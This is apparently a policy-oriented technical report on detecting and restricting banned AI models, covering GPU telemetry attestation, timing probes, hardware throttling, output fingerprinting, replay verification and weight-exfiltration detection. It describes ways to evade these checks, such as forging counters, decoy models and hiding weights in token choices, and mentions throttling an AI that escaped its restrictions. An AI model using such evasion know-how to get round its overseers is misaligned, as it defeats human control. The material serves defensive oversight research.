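Ethereum's miners earned coins by computing hashes until one met a target, so cards with a higher hash rate (hashes computed per second) earned more. In early 2021 a rise in Ethereum's price led miners to buy large numbers of gaming cards. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that drivers for the new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%, and that it would sell miners a separate line of cards.

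The company wanted to make mining less profitable, so it didn't need to stop it completely. *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* (Legit Reviews) gives the card's price as $329, and *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) estimates that the card could make a profit of about $5 a day at full speed. A miner would earn back the price in about 66 days at full speed and take at least twice as long at half speed.

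Nvidia published few details of how the limiter recognised mining. In *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (2021), Smith explained that Ethereum mining was easy to tell apart from games and other computing because memory speed limited it and nearly all the work was reading memory at random locations. The driver also checked for other signs, such as a narrow connection between the card and the computer, which is common in machines with many mining cards.

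Smith had not seen the limiter slow any other kind of work on the RTX 3060. However, PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reported that it also slowed mining of Ethereum Classic, which uses a nearly identical algorithm, while miners could produce other currencies at full speed. The limiter detected a type of calculation, so it slowed anything that used that calculation.

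Nvidia also tried to make the limiter hard to remove. According to Legit Reviews, Nvidia told reporters that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware had to complete a secure handshake. The card checked signatures on the driver and firmware, so a miner couldn't remove the limit just by editing the driver.

### How long the limit held

The first version failed about two weeks after the card went on sale, when Nvidia gave developers and Windows testers a driver containing internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but Smith pointed out that it had no expiry date and that people could keep sharing copies. It did less damage than it might have because it was for Windows, and large mining companies mostly used Linux. Some of the other checks also still worked.

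Nvidia tried again in May 2021 with a revised RTX 3060. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling announced that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would also have the limit. Nvidia labelled these three models "Lite Hash Rate". Their firmware blocked drivers older than a specified version, so miners could not go back to a driver without the limit.

This version lasted longer, but miners got around it in stages. By August 2021 the mining company NiceHash had a way to reach 70% of full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Another program used the remaining capacity to mine a second currency at the same time. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that in May 2022 NiceHash released software that restored full speed on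 almost every affected card. Tom's Hardware tested the software on an RTX 3080 Ti, and the hash rate rose from 77 million to about 109 million hashes a second, according to *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*.

Two newer cards had a third version of the limiter, which still worked after that release. Less than two weeks later, TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported that NiceHash could recover 90% of those cards' speed too.

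Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022. The next month, Nvidia removed the limit in a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). By then, the revised limiter had worked almost completely for about three months and partly for a year. The workarounds were built into mining software that anyone could download, so most miners needed no special skill to use them.

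### Why a banned model is harder to single out

Nvidia had an easier task than a regulator of AI models would have. Every Ethereum miner had to compute the same function, because the network rejected results from any other. Miners could reorganise the work but not change the calculation. The owner of a banned model, however, can change its calculations by quantising, pruning or fine-tuning it, and users will still accept its answers.

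Mining also differed from most of what gamers did with their cards, whereas a banned model does the same kind of work as permitted ones. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues cite research showing that matrix multiplications make up more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. A limiter triggered by heavy matrix multiplication would therefore slow nearly every AI service in a data centre. A narrower limiter could target a particular architecture, but it would still slow permitted models with that architecture, just as Nvidia's limiter slowed Ethereum Classic.

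Slowing a prohibited model would also achieve less than slowing cryptocurrency mining did. Halving the hash rate halved a miner's income, but halving the 14-billion-parameter model's maximum speed on an H200 would only reduce it from 171 tokens a second to about 85, which is still much faster than anyone reads. To enforce a ban, the GPU would have to refuse the job or slow it so much that nobody would want to use the model. Either response would make false alarms much more harmful.

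A cloud provider would have one advantage over Nvidia because it can stop its tenants from changing the firmware on rented GPUs. Miners owned their cards and could experiment on them for months, as could an operator who owns the hardware.

### Three guarantees for trustworthy readings

A check that relies on a GPU's own readings is useless if the operator can fake them. Monfared and colleagues write that even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. Rahman and Tajdari therefore ask for three guarantees before anyone relies on their classifier against an operator:

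1. **A protected way to read the counters.** The monitoring program must get its readings from a part of the GPU that the operator's software can't alter, such as firmware whose signature the chip has verified. Otherwise the operator can put a false driver between the counter and the monitor and report an idle GPU.
2. **Signed readings that nobody can replay.** The GPU signs each reading with a key built into the hardware, so that the operator can't substitute readings from another job. The verifier also sends a fresh random number with each request, which the GPU includes in its signed reply. A recording of yesterday's permitted work would contain the wrong number.
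3. **Verified monitoring software.** The hardware has to confirm that the monitor, the classifier and the code that prepares its data are all the approved versions. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

All three guarantees would matter just as much for a detector of banned models, if someone built one. They depend on one another. Signing a reading doesn't help if the operator can change the number before the GPU signs it, nor does an accurate reading if the operator has replaced the classifier.

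Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already sign attestation reports, but Nvidia would have to extend these to cover live readings of power and memory use.

The sensors are another weak point. Some owners of gaming cards alter the resistors that the card uses to measure its power, so that it can exceed its power limit. A GPU with an altered sensor would put a valid signature on the wrong reading. Comparing the reading with one from an outside meter could expose this. To check the reported power, Rahman and Tajdari recorded 49 workloads on a desktop computer with both a smart plug and the GPU's counters. However, a smart plug measures the whole computer, so an inspector would have to allow for the power used by its other parts.

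Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually verify a chip's activity with a smaller margin of error than any other method they consider. They also warn of severe security problems, such as suppliers that one side does not trust. States that distrust each other would need chip designs that both could examine, and a way to scan finished chips to confirm that they match the design. Baker and colleagues list both the designs and the scanning method as unfinished research.

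### Testing a GPU without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues ask what an inspector could learn if neither the computer nor the GPU were trustworthy. Their answer is to give the GPU a task and time how long it takes. If the GPU is busy with other work, it will take longer. They built four tests, each of which occupies a different part of the chip:

- **Random search.** The GPU tries many inputs until one produces a hash below a target, much as a cryptocurrency miner does. This occupies its ordinary processing cores and memory.
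- **A chain of calculations.** Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors cannot speed up a single chain. The time is therefore much more predictable than for a random search.
- **Matrix multiplication.** This occupies the tensor cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.
- **Memory.** The inspector fills part of the GPU's memory with random data and, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that requires reading it. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's main memory to make room for something else, the reply takes longer.

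The researchers ran the tests on two Nvidia GPUs, an older T4 and an H100. Language models running at the same time slowed the GPU's replies, and larger models generally slowed them more. The memory test produced the clearest result. On the H100, moving a 60-gigabyte block of random data to main memory delayed the reply by more than 350 milliseconds. A model with 72 billion weights was too large to fit beside the block, so part of the data moved to main memory, which the test detected.

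That result doesn't hold for a small banned model. A 60-gigabyte block on an H200 would leave 81 gigabytes free, enough for the 14-billion-parameter model and a large key-value cache. The inspector would have to fill more than 113 of the GPU's 141 gigabytes to keep the model from fitting at 16 bits per weight, and more than 134 at 4 bits. Filling that much memory would also make the GPU useless for most permitted work.

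Running the other three tests continuously uses extra power and memory, and some of them noticeably slow a legitimate AI service. The memory test has little effect on speed or power, but it occupies a lot of memory.

An operator might also send the tasks to a different GPU. Monfared and colleagues propose a partial defence that uses the tiny rounding errors in a GPU's arithmetic, which vary between types of GPU. Two GPUs of the same type, such as two H200s, would produce the same errors, so an operator could use one to answer the inspector and the other to run the banned model. Monfared and colleagues accept that limitation for their purposes, but it would be a serious gap in a ban.

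They did not set thresholds for suspicion or measure how often the tests would be wrong. The tests could still help check that a GPU is idle when its owner says it is, or that it is not running a very large model, but they could not distinguish two models that put the same load on the GPU.

### Hardware that slows chosen kinds of work

Chip designers have also begun to study how a GPU could slow some kinds of work more than others. *Differential architecture*, a paper for the 2026 International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA), proposes hardware that limits the performance of targeted applications, according to Rahman and Tajdari. They suggest classifying every workload and then using such hardware to enforce the rules automatically.

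Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed controls of this kind. They simulated an A100 running the main calculations of several language models and restricted different parts of its memory system. The most effective controls acted on the L2 cache, which keeps recently used data on the chip so that the GPU doesn't have to fetch it from main memory again.

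| Restriction at its strongest setting | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reduced to an eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache takes eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% |
| Cache sends data at an eighth of its normal rate | 66% | 19% |
| Each core's local memory allows an eighth as many accesses at once | 63% | 17% |

Prefill reuses the same data many times, so it slows down when less of that data fits in the cache. Decode does little arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches, so the GPU can't make up for a delay in fetching by doing other calculations while it waits. The controls would need very little extra circuitry, and even the slowest would take full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100.

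These controls could not single out one model. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 have nearly the same layers and would use the cache in nearly the same way, so any setting that slowed one would slow the other. A smaller cache would probably also slow training, since the forward pass resembles prefill. Ma and Forzani would have a separate detector decide when to slow a GPU. They suggest either a classifier on the chip, which would require advances in understanding how models work, or a signed command from a trusted authority.

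The controls are also designed mainly for a different threat, a powerful AI system that has escaped its software restrictions. Slowing such a system down would give people time to investigate or force it to rely on a weaker model. For a small banned model, even an 80% slowdown would leave a ceiling of about 34 tokens a second for one user, which is fast enough for a chatbot. The controls would hurt a large commercial service much more, because it would need about five times as many GPUs to serve the same number of users.

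Chip makers could also build a restriction permanently into the design. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that run inference well but are too inefficient for training, and estimate that developing them would take one to four years. Such chips could help enforce limits on training, but they would not stop someone who is only serving a banned model, because they are designed for inference.

### Nvidia's case against built-in controls

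Nvidia opposes built-in kill switches, a position it set out in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Chinese regulators had recently summoned the company over alleged security risks in its AI chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* says the post was also a response to American proposals to track or disable chips.

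Nvidia's main argument is that a hidden switch would be a security risk, because hackers or hostile governments could find it and use it. Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, and a control that can disable every chip is a single point of failure. Nvidia cites the precedent of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' trust.

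Nvidia does not object to software that customers choose to install. It contrasts a kill switch with features that the owner controls, such as remotely wiping a lost phone. Its own Fleet Intelligence service is voluntary, and Nvidia says it only reads data and cannot change a GPU's settings. Nvidia is also releasing the source code for the service's software so that customers can check what it collects. According to Converge Digest, the software includes some of Nvidia's attestation tools. But it runs on the customer's own machines, so an operator who wants to deceive a regulator could alter it.

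The Ethereum limiter falls between these two categories. Owners had no option to turn it off, but Nvidia announced it in advance, and it worked without a remote command. A regulator's check could work the same way and avoid some of Nvidia's objections. But Ethereum's algorithm stayed the same, whereas a list of banned models would keep growing, so someone would have to send updates to the chips. Anyone who gained control of those updates could block a lawful model.

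People who favour on-chip governance share some of these concerns. Ma and Forzani also call a full shutdown switch a single point of failure, and offer gradual slowing as a less disruptive option. Baker and colleagues urge caution about systems that both verify and enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make it harder for one government to misuse the system, but would not protect against a flaw that let an attacker bypass the approvals.

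They also argue that chip makers may be worse off without such checks. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to whole countries, which affects harmless customers as well as military ones. If sellers could verify how customers used exported chips, governments might allow more sales. Ansari points out that export controls already depend on knowing who uses a chip after its sale and for what purpose, but provide no way to check.

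The case for built-in checks is strongest when the chip only reports. A flawed reporting system might expose customers' information or miss a violation, but a flaw in a kill switch could shut down a hospital's computers. Customers would still object to a report they couldn't turn off, and Nvidia probably would too, given its insistence on user control.

### Chips that would not have the check

New checks would not automatically apply to chips already in use. When Nvidia introduced its limiter, it said the limiter would not affect GPUs it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. A regulator might demand an update for older chips, but an operator trying to evade the checks could keep the old firmware and a compatible driver. Baker and colleagues write that governments might have to replace insecure chips or attach external monitoring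 devices to them.

A check in a GPU driver is easier to remove if the driver is open source. Since 2022 Nvidia has published the source code of the part of its Linux driver that runs inside the operating system. If that part contained a check, a programmer could delete it and build a new version. To prevent this, Nvidia could move the check into the closed firmware, or make the firmware accept only drivers signed by Nvidia. Requiring signatures would also stop customers from using modified drivers for legitimate reasons, such as fixing faults.

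A check in Nvidia's products would also not cover chips from AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Each company has its own drivers and firmware, so a regulator would need every major manufacturer to cooperate, including those in countries that do not support the ban. Moving a model from one maker's chips to another's takes some work, but the weights are only numbers, and popular AI software already runs on several kinds of chip.

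## Identifying a model from its outputs or by re-running its work

A permitted model and a banned fine-tuned copy of it can use a GPU in the same way, but they don't always produce the same text. A model's weights determine how likely each next token is, so its answers are evidence about its weights. An inspector can compare the answers with those of a reference copy, or re-run the work to check that the declared model produced it. Researchers designed most of these tests for customers who suspect that a service is giving them a cheaper model than the one it advertises.

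### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Models choose each token partly at random, so one model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and a single pair of answers shows little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers:

1. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.
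2. A program measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token or character.
3. The program combines the average similarities into one number: *difference = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups*.
4. It then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large if both groups came from the same model.

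Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The reference copy answers "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two answers match 68% of the time if both come from the reference copy, and 50% of the time if both come from the service or if one comes from each. The difference is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. For two copies of the same model, the difference would average zero.

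With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical altered copy 77.4% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The alterations were quantisation and watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's text. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, and the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

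Tests in summer 2024 covered 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends prompts. Nine companies ran these endpoints, which were all supposed to serve Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 endpoints were statistically incompatible with the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. A failure doesn't prove deception, because a company may have quantised the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings.

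This result is a problem for using the test to enforce a ban. If the customer with the rented H200 declares a permitted model and serves a banned one, comparing the answers with the permitted model's would probably expose the substitution. But about a third of these ordinary commercial services would have failed the same check.

An inspector can compare a model's answers with those of the banned model, but a quantised copy of the banned model may fail to match, and the inspector then learns only that the two are not identical. A match isn't conclusive either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and cautioned that passing does not certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the answers it samples.

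A regulator might do better to measure the distance between two models. When Gao and colleagues estimated the distances between 13 models, models from the same family were usually closer than models of the same size. A banned model's descendants might therefore be distinguishable from unrelated models, although a permitted parent would be close too.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are poor at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in four languages, usually 30 times each, for about $34 in total.

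The answers to each question form a distribution, and the 40 distributions together are the model's fingerprint. Bruckner compares two fingerprints with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. The typical divergence was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

An inspector accepts that a service runs a particular model if the distance is below a threshold. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true matches and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only eight of the 40 combinations of question and language, or about 120 queries, the error rate was 10.6%.

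Suppose a regulator used the full test to screen 1,000 public services, ten of which ran a banned model. At these error rates, it would find about nine of the ten and wrongly match about 72 others. The regulator could use the matches to choose services for a longer test, but not to accuse anyone of running a banned model.

Real services would probably be harder to screen. When two companies served the same model, the typical distance rose to 0.23, and in 10 of 34 comparisons the distance was within the range Bruckner found between different models. The study also excluded models that always reason before answering, because reasoning changes how they arrive at the answer.

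Bruckner also tested whether a fingerprint could place an unfamiliar model in the right family, by removing each model from the collection in turn and assigning it to the family of its nearest remaining neighbour. The assignment was right for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% by chance. Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from DeepSeek-V3, was closest to three DeepSeek models. But one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which derives from Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama. Heavy further training can therefore erase the evidence of a model's origin, so a regulator who banned a model and all its descendants could miss some of the descendants.

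A service could also recognise the test questions and send only those to a permitted model. Bruckner's questions are ordinary enough to reword in many ways, but Bruckner did not test whether the fingerprint survives rewording. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that output fingerprints can also be imitated.

### Recognising a model in encrypted traffic

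A cloud provider usually can't read the answers a customer's model sends, but it can see the encrypted traffic. Many chat services send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size and timing of each piece visible.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded this traffic for ten open models with roughly 3 to 15 billion weights. They sent each model 60 prompts, 100 times each. A classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time, and 92.2% of the time in a test with 20 models.

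The time between packets alone identified the model only 66.5% of the time on prompts that the classifier had not seen. Measurements of bursts, runs of packets travelling in the same direction, identified it 94.2% of the time, because they reflect the size of each piece of text as well as its timing.

Two of the ten models, the base version of Qwen3-14B and a copy with further training in scientific reasoning, are especially relevant to a ban. They have the same architecture, yet the classifier recognised 100% of the base model's traffic and 96.7% of the copy's. This is probably because the two models write different text, which changes the sizes of the pieces. A network recording might therefore reveal more about the weights on the rented H200 than a probe on its power cable would.

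The test was easier than a search of a real cloud would be. The classifier chose from a short list of models, all recorded in one laboratory. It learned to recognise the whole serving system, so different serving software could change the pattern. Adding instructions around the prompts reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. A customer could also obscure the pattern by sending each answer in one piece or padding every piece to the same size.

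Monitoring traffic this closely would also intrude on users' privacy. Pouryousef and colleagues could tell from the same recordings what kind of request a user had made, such as coding or mathematics, 76.7% of the time.

### Why the same model gives different answers

An inspector with a copy of the declared model and a log of its work can try to reproduce the answers. Software uses a number called the seed to make a model's random choices. With the same seed, prompt and settings, the same model should produce the same answer.

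Re-running a model on the same input often doesn't produce exactly the same output, because GPUs round their results and the order of a calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.8, the total rounds to 1,001. The order can depend on the type of GPU, the software, and how many other users' requests the GPU is processing.

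These tiny errors can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and everything after that token may then be different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different answers, even though the software was set to always choose the most likely token.

### How DiFR checks an answer

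DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", allows for these differences. Its main version works like this:

1. The provider records the prompt, the answer, the seed and the settings.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, as in prefill. This gives a score for every possible token at every position. Since the verifier follows the provider's text, one different token doesn't throw off the rest.
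3. The verifier uses the seed to recreate the random numbers that the provider's software added to the scores, and finds the token with the highest total.
4. If that token is the one in the answer, the gap is zero. Otherwise, the gap is the difference between the two tokens' totals.
5. The verifier limits extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

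For example, the verifier might calculate totals of 5.5 for "dog" and 5.3 for "cat". If the answer contains "cat", the gap is 0.2, which a rounding error could explain. A gap of 4 would be much more suspicious.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, so the verifier can detect a genuine mismatch once it has checked enough text. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. The scores cover only thresholds with a false-positive rate below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

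| Tokens checked | Model quantised to 4 bits | Key-value cache reduced to 8 bits | Slightly more random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Karvonen and colleagues report a headline score above 0.999 for 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens. That score covers every threshold, including ones that would cause too many false alarms. At false-positive rates below 1%, the score for 300 tokens is 0.977.

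The experiments did not test replacing the declared model with a different one or a fine-tuned copy. An unrelated model should be easier to detect than a quantised copy, because it would choose different tokens more often. A lightly fine-tuned copy might take many more tokens to detect.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, since a model often processes existing tokens (prefill) three to five times as fast as it generates new ones (decode). A verifier can also check only a small random sample. But checking requires the model's weights, so the owner of a private model would have to share them with the inspector or run the check itself.

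The second version of DiFR compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes. The provider saves a compressed record of them, and the verifier computes its own to compare. This detects 4-bit quantisation after only two tokens, but it does not prove that the declared model produced the answer. A customer could generate the text with a banned model, run a permitted model over it, and save the permitted model's activations. The first version is harder to fool this way because the tokens must also match the seed.

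Cryptography could provide stronger evidence. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model performed a calculation without revealing the model's weights. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that one proof system takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

### Looking for stolen weights in ordinary answers

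*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* uses the same kind of replay to stop theft. An attacker who controls an AI company's server could hide the model's weights in its answers. For example, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. If the seed determines every token, the attacker has almost no choices left to hide data in.

Because of rounding errors, about 2% of tokens in the experiments had more than one plausible choice. If each of those positions allowed two tokens, the attacker could send one bit for every 50 tokens.

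The verifier has to decide how unlikely a token must be before it raises an alarm. A stricter threshold leaves an attacker less room to hide information but flags more honest answers. On Qwen3-30B, the researchers found settings that limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that limit, a thief who could otherwise send out a one-terabyte model in about a day would need more than 200 days. The abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but the list of contributions gives 0.01%, so the number of false alarms could differ by up to a factor of 100.

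An inspector enforcing a ban would face a similar choice. A loose threshold would allow for ordinary differences between GPUs, but it might also let a slightly altered copy of the declared model pass.

### When the customer offers no access

All the output tests require a way to send prompts to the model, and replay requires logs. A company accused of serving the wrong model usually has a public endpoint and customers who want to check which model they are getting, but someone running a banned model privately has neither.

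If the customer with the H200 sells a chatbot to the public, an inspector can buy access and compare its answers with the banned model's. The inspector has no answers to compare if the customer uses the model alone or shares it only with a few trusted people. The cloud provider could still record encrypted traffic, unless the customer uses the model only inside the rented machine.

Even a public service can be hard to compare with a reference. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five commercial versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't have the seeds, so they asked each service to choose the most likely token every time. Two services differed from the reference, probably in large part because they used an older prompt format with different built-in instructions. A customer who gives a banned model unusual instructions could create the same kind of difference. A service could also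 run the declared model only when someone asks for the most likely token every time.

A cloud provider could require customers to declare their models and hand over logs and random seeds. The provider could then re-run the declared model to find any logged answers that came from a different one. But customers choose what to log, and would presumably leave out a banned model's work.

### Proving that no other model ran

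A dishonest provider can use the declared model to answer the verifier and a different one to serve everyone else. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a method meant to prevent this. For every answer, the provider must publish a cryptographic commitment to a record of the model's internal activity before it knows which parts of the record the verifier will check, so it can't change the record later without being detected. In tests with three declared models of up to 9 billion weights, the method caught all 17 substitutes, and the commitments slowed processing by at most 2.1% when the provider handled 32 requests together.

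Liu points out that a provider could still serve users from one model and run the declared model alongside it to produce the records. Running both would eliminate the savings for a company that substitutes a cheaper model, but a customer who wants to use a banned model might accept the extra cost. The rented H200 has enough memory to hold both models.

Marking the text has a similar limitation. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train models to leave a secret statistical pattern in the short reasoning summaries that some services show users. The auditor has to enrol each permitted model in advance, and the provider has to cooperate. The pattern is evidence about which model wrote the summary, but a different model could have written the answer.

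Even perfect proof of which model produced an answer covers only that answer. If an inspector replays 10,000 logged answers and they all pass, the declared model produced those 10,000, but the GPU may have run another model between them or at the same time. Attestation of the loaded weights leaves the same gap if the customer can start other software afterwards.

To rule out another model, the inspector has to account for everything the machine sends out or everything the GPU does. The scheme for detecting stolen weights takes the first approach. All messages leave through a trusted gateway, which logs them and blocks any it can't match to a prompt. A separate server replays a random selection, so the operator can't predict which answers it will check. This would make it risky to send out a banned model's answers from a machine that only serves a chatbot. It would be much less useful for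 a research group that also sends out data and program files, because no language model can reproduce those by replay, and a banned model's answers could leave among them.

Accounting for everything the GPU does is harder. Even when an inspector can re-run the declared work, a small banned model could still run within the limit that Kimpson and colleagues calculated from power readings.

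## Where inference runs beyond the large cloud providers

Every method described so far needs someone with access to the hardware, its network traffic or the model's answers. For the customer with the rented H200, that is usually the cloud provider. But the customer could move the banned 14-billion-parameter model to a private server or a gaming PC, where only the owner can see what is running. How much a ban enforced in the large clouds could achieve depends on how much computing power lies outside them and how capable a model can run there.

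### The largest clouds

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026, so the 29% owned by others comes to more than four million H100-equivalents.

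The 71% figure overstates how much computing a check on cloud customers would cover, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. Meta has no cloud division, and Google keeps part of its computing for its own models and products. Both companies operate those chips themselves, so no separate provider monitors them. Microsoft also rents chips from smaller clouds and provides them to its own customers, so a regulator would have to decide whether Microsoft or the smaller cloud must do the monitoring.

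The concentration of the cloud market still makes the regulator's job easier. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than half of it, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, 2026). A rule that bound these three companies would reach a large share of cloud customers, though the companies would still struggle to tell which model a customer had loaded.

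### Smaller clouds and inference resellers

Smaller companies that rent out AI chips are often called neoclouds. Other companies, called inference providers, rent chips, load an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) and sell access to it. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in November 2026 that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offered the latest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

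A regulator could find a banned model in a public catalogue like these without run-time detection, because the provider advertises the model by name. The provider also chose the model and loaded the weights, so it knows what it is serving, and a government could order the providers under its jurisdiction to stop. Detection would matter only if a provider kept serving the model under another name. Because the service is public, an inspector could then compare its answers with those of a reference copy.

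The order would probably disrupt a lot of lawful business. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, had open weights. Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's traffic, but the figures show that many people already use models through companies that did not develop them.

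A customer who rents a bare GPU from a neocloud and loads private weights is harder to find. The case is the same as that of the customer with the rented H200, except that the provider is smaller and probably has fewer people to investigate flags. Nobody has published a figure for the neoclouds' total computing capacity. Epoch AI puts a "significant minority" of the world's chips under "Other", which covers buyers that are not large clouds, leading AI developers or Chinese companies.

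### Company-owned servers

Some of those "Other" chips are presumably in servers that companies, universities and government agencies run for themselves. No cloud provider holds billing records for such a server or can scan its memory, and an outside inspector would need a legal right to enter the building.

One server can hold a very capable model. Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion weights. At four bits each, they take up 550 gigabytes, which fit in the 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory on a server with eight H200s. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At four bits each, they would need 1,400 gigabytes, which is too much for eight H200s but would just fit on eight of Nvidia's newer B200s.

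In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

Baker and colleagues considered which of their six kinds of verification might still work on deployments this small. They doubt that whistleblowers or staff interviews would help, because so few people need to be involved. They also doubt that power sensors would help, because a small deployment's power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error. That leaves checks built into the chips and, for models spread over several GPUs, devices that intercept the data the chips exchange.

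### Personal computers

The banned model in the running example can run on a single gaming card, without a server. Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model even at 16 bits per weight and leave 4 gigabytes for the key-value cache. Epoch AI put the card's price at under $2,500 in August 2025, and its list of models that run on one such card includes Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B.

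The card would also be fast enough. Its memory bandwidth of about 1.8 terabytes a second allows at most 64 tokens a second for one user at 16 bits and 257 at four bits.

Some newer models suited to personal computers are larger. Neoteric (2026), a technology blog, reported that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could run on a computer with 22 gigabytes of memory shared between the processor and graphics chip. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token, so it can run with modest memory bandwidth.

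| Model | Number of weights | Memory at 4 bits per weight | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banned model in the running example | 14 billion | 7 GB | Many laptops |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One gaming card |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One gaming card, or a laptop with enough shared memory |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | One server with eight H200s |
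| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | One server with eight B200s |

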